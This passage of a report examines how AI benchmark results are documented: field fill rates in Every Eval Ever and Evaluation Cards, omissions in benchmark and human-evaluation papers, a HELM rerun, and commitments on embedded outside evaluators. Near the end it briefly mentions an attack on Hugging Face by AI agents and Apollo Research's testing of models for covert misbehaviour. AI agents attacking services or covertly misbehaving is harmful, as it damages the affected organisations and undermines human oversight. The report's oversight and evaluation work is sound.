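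Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside testers on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, outside testers' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and developers' records had 0.0%. They conclude that developers document their own results less well. This may be right, but the audit measured only what had reached the collection. A developer might give the temperature in a footnote that nobody copied, and a figure of exactly zero suggests that the gap is partly due to how developers' scores enter the collection. Checking the developers' original reports for the same 180 pairs would show how much of the gap this explains.

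For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The higher share for agent benchmarks is unfortunate because an agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold.

The audit found only 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points for a percentage. That rate applies only to these groups, not to all published scores. Among the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had a metric that diverged, presumably because the parties had no metric in common for most pairs. On MMLU-Pro, scores diverged for only 6 of the 166 models that several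 organizations had reported on.

Chance alone can produce a difference of 5 points. In the earlier example of a 100-item benchmark, two runs of an unchanged model on the same items would differ by more than that about a third of the time. Errors in matching names are another possible cause. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If the software treated two different benchmarks as one, their scores would seem to disagree. Chance or name-matching errors, rather than differences in how people ran the tests, therefore probably explain some of the 94 disagreements.

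In the audit, the median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 description fields filled (10.7%), mainly because most benchmarks had no description card in the system yet. Only 211 of the 635 had one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card were 93% complete and those without were 11% complete. Benchmarks without a card may still have good documentation elsewhere.

### Fill rates in Every Eval Ever

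Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors fill each field in Every Eval Ever. The table gives some of the results from May 2026.

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |

These averages give equal weight to each of the 31 harnesses and reporting formats in the collection, however many results it supplied. If one format had 10 results, all with a temperature, and another had 990 results without a temperature, the average over formats would be 50%, although only 1% of the results would have a temperature. This weighting probably explains most of the difference between the 23% in the table and the 6% in the Evaluation Cards audit, which draws on the same collection but counts results.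 Similarly, the platform is given for 27% of results when averaged over formats, but for under 2% of all results.

The share of results with a sample count may therefore be well below 30%. Without the count, readers can't calculate even the simplest standard error. They can sometimes look up the benchmark's size, but that won't help if the tester ran only part of it.

### What research papers leave out

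Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks and their public code. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older, static sets of questions or programming problems. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five fields.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and scoring code | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
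| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers got full marks for the harness, because none identified the software environment by its digest, a hash of the packaged environment. Several gave a tag instead. A tag is a name that the owner can reassign to a different package, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may get different software.

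A single auditor scored every paper once, and some of the scores look inconsistent. SWE-bench and AgentBench both report the decoding method and one attempt per task, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for model settings and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reported training compute, while SWE-bench reported its training time and got 0. Giving MBPP 0 as well would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59, which still leaves a wide gap.

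The agent papers' lower average comes from fields other than the harness, especially cost and the details of the benchmark version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls the average down, but by their own figures it would fall slightly, to 0.36, without that field. They call the audit a pilot and want a second auditor and a sample of 50 to 100 papers. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it can't show how developers report scores on those benchmarks today.

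Records of human labelling have similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by a model. Only 46% of the papers reported a figure for agreement between annotators, and only about half did so even among those that said they had several annotators. The number of samples was missing from 15% of papers and the number of annotators from 23%. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none had calculated in advance how many samples they needed.

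The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details the survey checked, although Mei and colleagues would expect 15 or 16 from most studies. They counted any mention of a detail, however vague, so the real gaps are probably larger. A missing agreement figure is not always a fault, since a study with one annotator has no agreement to report and one that settles every label by discussion may not need to report it. The survey's own coding was also imperfect, with a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions on a test set of five papers.

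Reporting seems to have improved. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites an earlier review of 135 papers, of which only 18% analysed agreement. The two reviews cover different kinds of papers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

These gaps matter because researchers increasingly check automated judges against human labels. Half of the 284 papers used a language model as a judge, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when papers used human labels to check the judge.

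### Rerunning the HELM benchmarks

The HELM rerun mentioned earlier shows how well results can be reproduced from a fairly good record. Batzner and colleagues ran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They compared their scores with the official ones item by item, matching items by a hash of the text and counting two scores as equal only if they were numerically the same.

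In 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the two sides had items in common, and the official and new scores agreed on most of them. The other three combinations all involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product, where the changed row order had given the two sides different items. Both sides had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the texts matched. The team confirmed the cause by installing the old version of pandas, the data-processing package responsible, and getting the official items again.

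The largest disagreement among the comparable items came from the empty Pythia replies described earlier. The Every Eval Ever record shows only that these replies were empty. HELM's lower-level files show that the model had written something, but each reply began with a line break and the harness was set to cut replies at the first line break. The official run used a commercial service, Together.ai, and the rerun used software on the team's own machines. The records don't show why the service's replies began with a line break.

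On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores matched for about 92% of the items with all three models. The settings called for a temperature of 1, so some disagreement was inevitable. If the model has a chance *p* of getting an item right, two independent runs will get the same score on it with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A chance of about 4% on every item would give 92% agreement. A higher average chance could also give 92% if the model recalled some facts nearly always and others almost never. Random sampling is therefore a plausible explanation, though 92% agreement does not prove it.

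The official WikiFact settings also specify five replies per prompt, but the log stores only one, and the official score for the best of five replies is identical to the score for one. The rerun stored all five. A reader who trusted the settings would have thought that the official run and the rerun had done the same thing.

Several other combinations, mostly with Pythia, had small disagreements that the team could not explain. The model had given different answers to the same items. Possible causes include the version of the weights, the numerical precision and the serving software, but the records don't show which was responsible. All the tests involved single questions and answers, and a rerun of an agent benchmark could go wrong at many more points.

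### Objections to disclosure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could disclose everything they ask for and still have used the wrong benchmark for its question. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the settings of the test. Disclosure doesn't solve either problem, but it lets critics examine details such as the judge's error rates.

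Good documentation can also make a weak test look respectable. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation, a form of what critics call safetywashing. Their system therefore gives no grades or pass marks, which is sensible, though a developer can still quote the completeness percentage.

A model's settings are worth recording even if its developer will soon retire it. Nobody can rerun the test after that, but readers will go on comparing new models with the old score, and for that they need to know what the score measured.

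The objection about effort is well supported. Evaluation Cards has one field for a link to a preregistered plan and another for whether the model or benchmark is still maintained, and both were empty for all 635 benchmarks. Mei and colleagues accept that researchers who are changing a model quickly may reasonably put speed first. They also show that the essential facts about a human evaluation fit into one paragraph, so writing them up is a small part of the work. Finding the details again months later takes more effort, but a tester can avoid this by having software save them during the run.

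The need to keep some items secret is a good reason to publish only a hash of them, as described earlier, but not to withhold the number of items, the judge's error rates or the exclusions.

Finally, a record can be wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions in the twelve papers they examined but no false statements. This is only mildly reassuring, because they compared each paper with its own public code and reran nothing. Honest mistakes are easy to find. For example, in their methods section, Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for their yes-or-no questions, but the same figures are 73% and 0.54 in the sample paragraph they offer as a template for other researchers.

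Automatic checks catch few errors of this kind. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validation program rejects a record with a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it accepts a temperature of 999. The maintainers of Every Eval Ever never overwrite an accepted record to fix an error. They add a corrected record and link it to the original, or mark the original as retracted or disputed, so that earlier analyses remain traceable. This procedure was still a proposal when Batzner and colleagues described it, because nobody had yet disputed a record.

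### Making records more reliable

Automatic logging is the best remedy for omissions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that the researchers in their audit left out details because they weren't prompted to include them, so changing the harness would help more than stricter peer review. They added about 30 lines of code to each of two agent harnesses to save a record at the end of every run. The code is a demonstration and is not ready for general use. Testers who use HELM, Inspect or lm-eval-harness already have logs they can convert for Every Eval Ever.

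A log can contain only information available to the software. It may store a temperature that the provider ignored, and someone still has to write down why the tester excluded a run and how she chose the judge.

Item-level outputs are the best protection against mistakes in the rest of the record, because other people can recalculate the score from them. The stored replies exposed the empty answers and the missing WikiFact replies in the HELM logs. Item-level outputs are also useful for new research. Batzner and colleagues used other testers' item-level results to estimate the difficulty of individual questions in three benchmarks, without running any model themselves. However, replies can contain dangerous instructions or private information, and publishing the items makes it easier to train models on them.

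A tester signs a record digitally with a secret key, and anyone can use her public key to check that the record came from her and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the record is true, and she could run the test five times and sign only the best result. Signing and publishing the plan before the first run would make that harder. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed cryptographic proofs that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score.

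Outside evaluators with enough access can check details of a published record that a signature can't verify. For example, an evaluator working inside a developer could count the runs in the company's logs and compare the record with the settings the company used.

### What developers had adopted by October 2026

Leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

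At a meeting with President Trump at the end of that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that evaluators still have no uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess, and face possible conflicts of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks them to be open about their methods, findings, kind of access and terms of work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months.

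Embedded evaluators would also need to record which version of a model they tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Readers could make little use of a score from an earlier version without a version label and a date.

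All these promises concern access, which doesn't guarantee a useful record. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still publish a harm rate without the judge's error rates or the number of items.

There is little public evidence that the large developers have adopted any of the record formats. Reuel and colleagues say they are working to integrate Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face and are in contact with the US and British government institutes that test AI, but this contact does not amount to adoption. Batzner and colleagues concede that their format's value depends on wide use and that companies may keep omitting their own models' settings.

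Benchmark maintainers can act without waiting for developers to agree. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a record with each score, check its format and show in the public table which fields the tester filled in. This requires no new model runs, and developers who want a place on the leaderboard would have a reason to supply the missing details.
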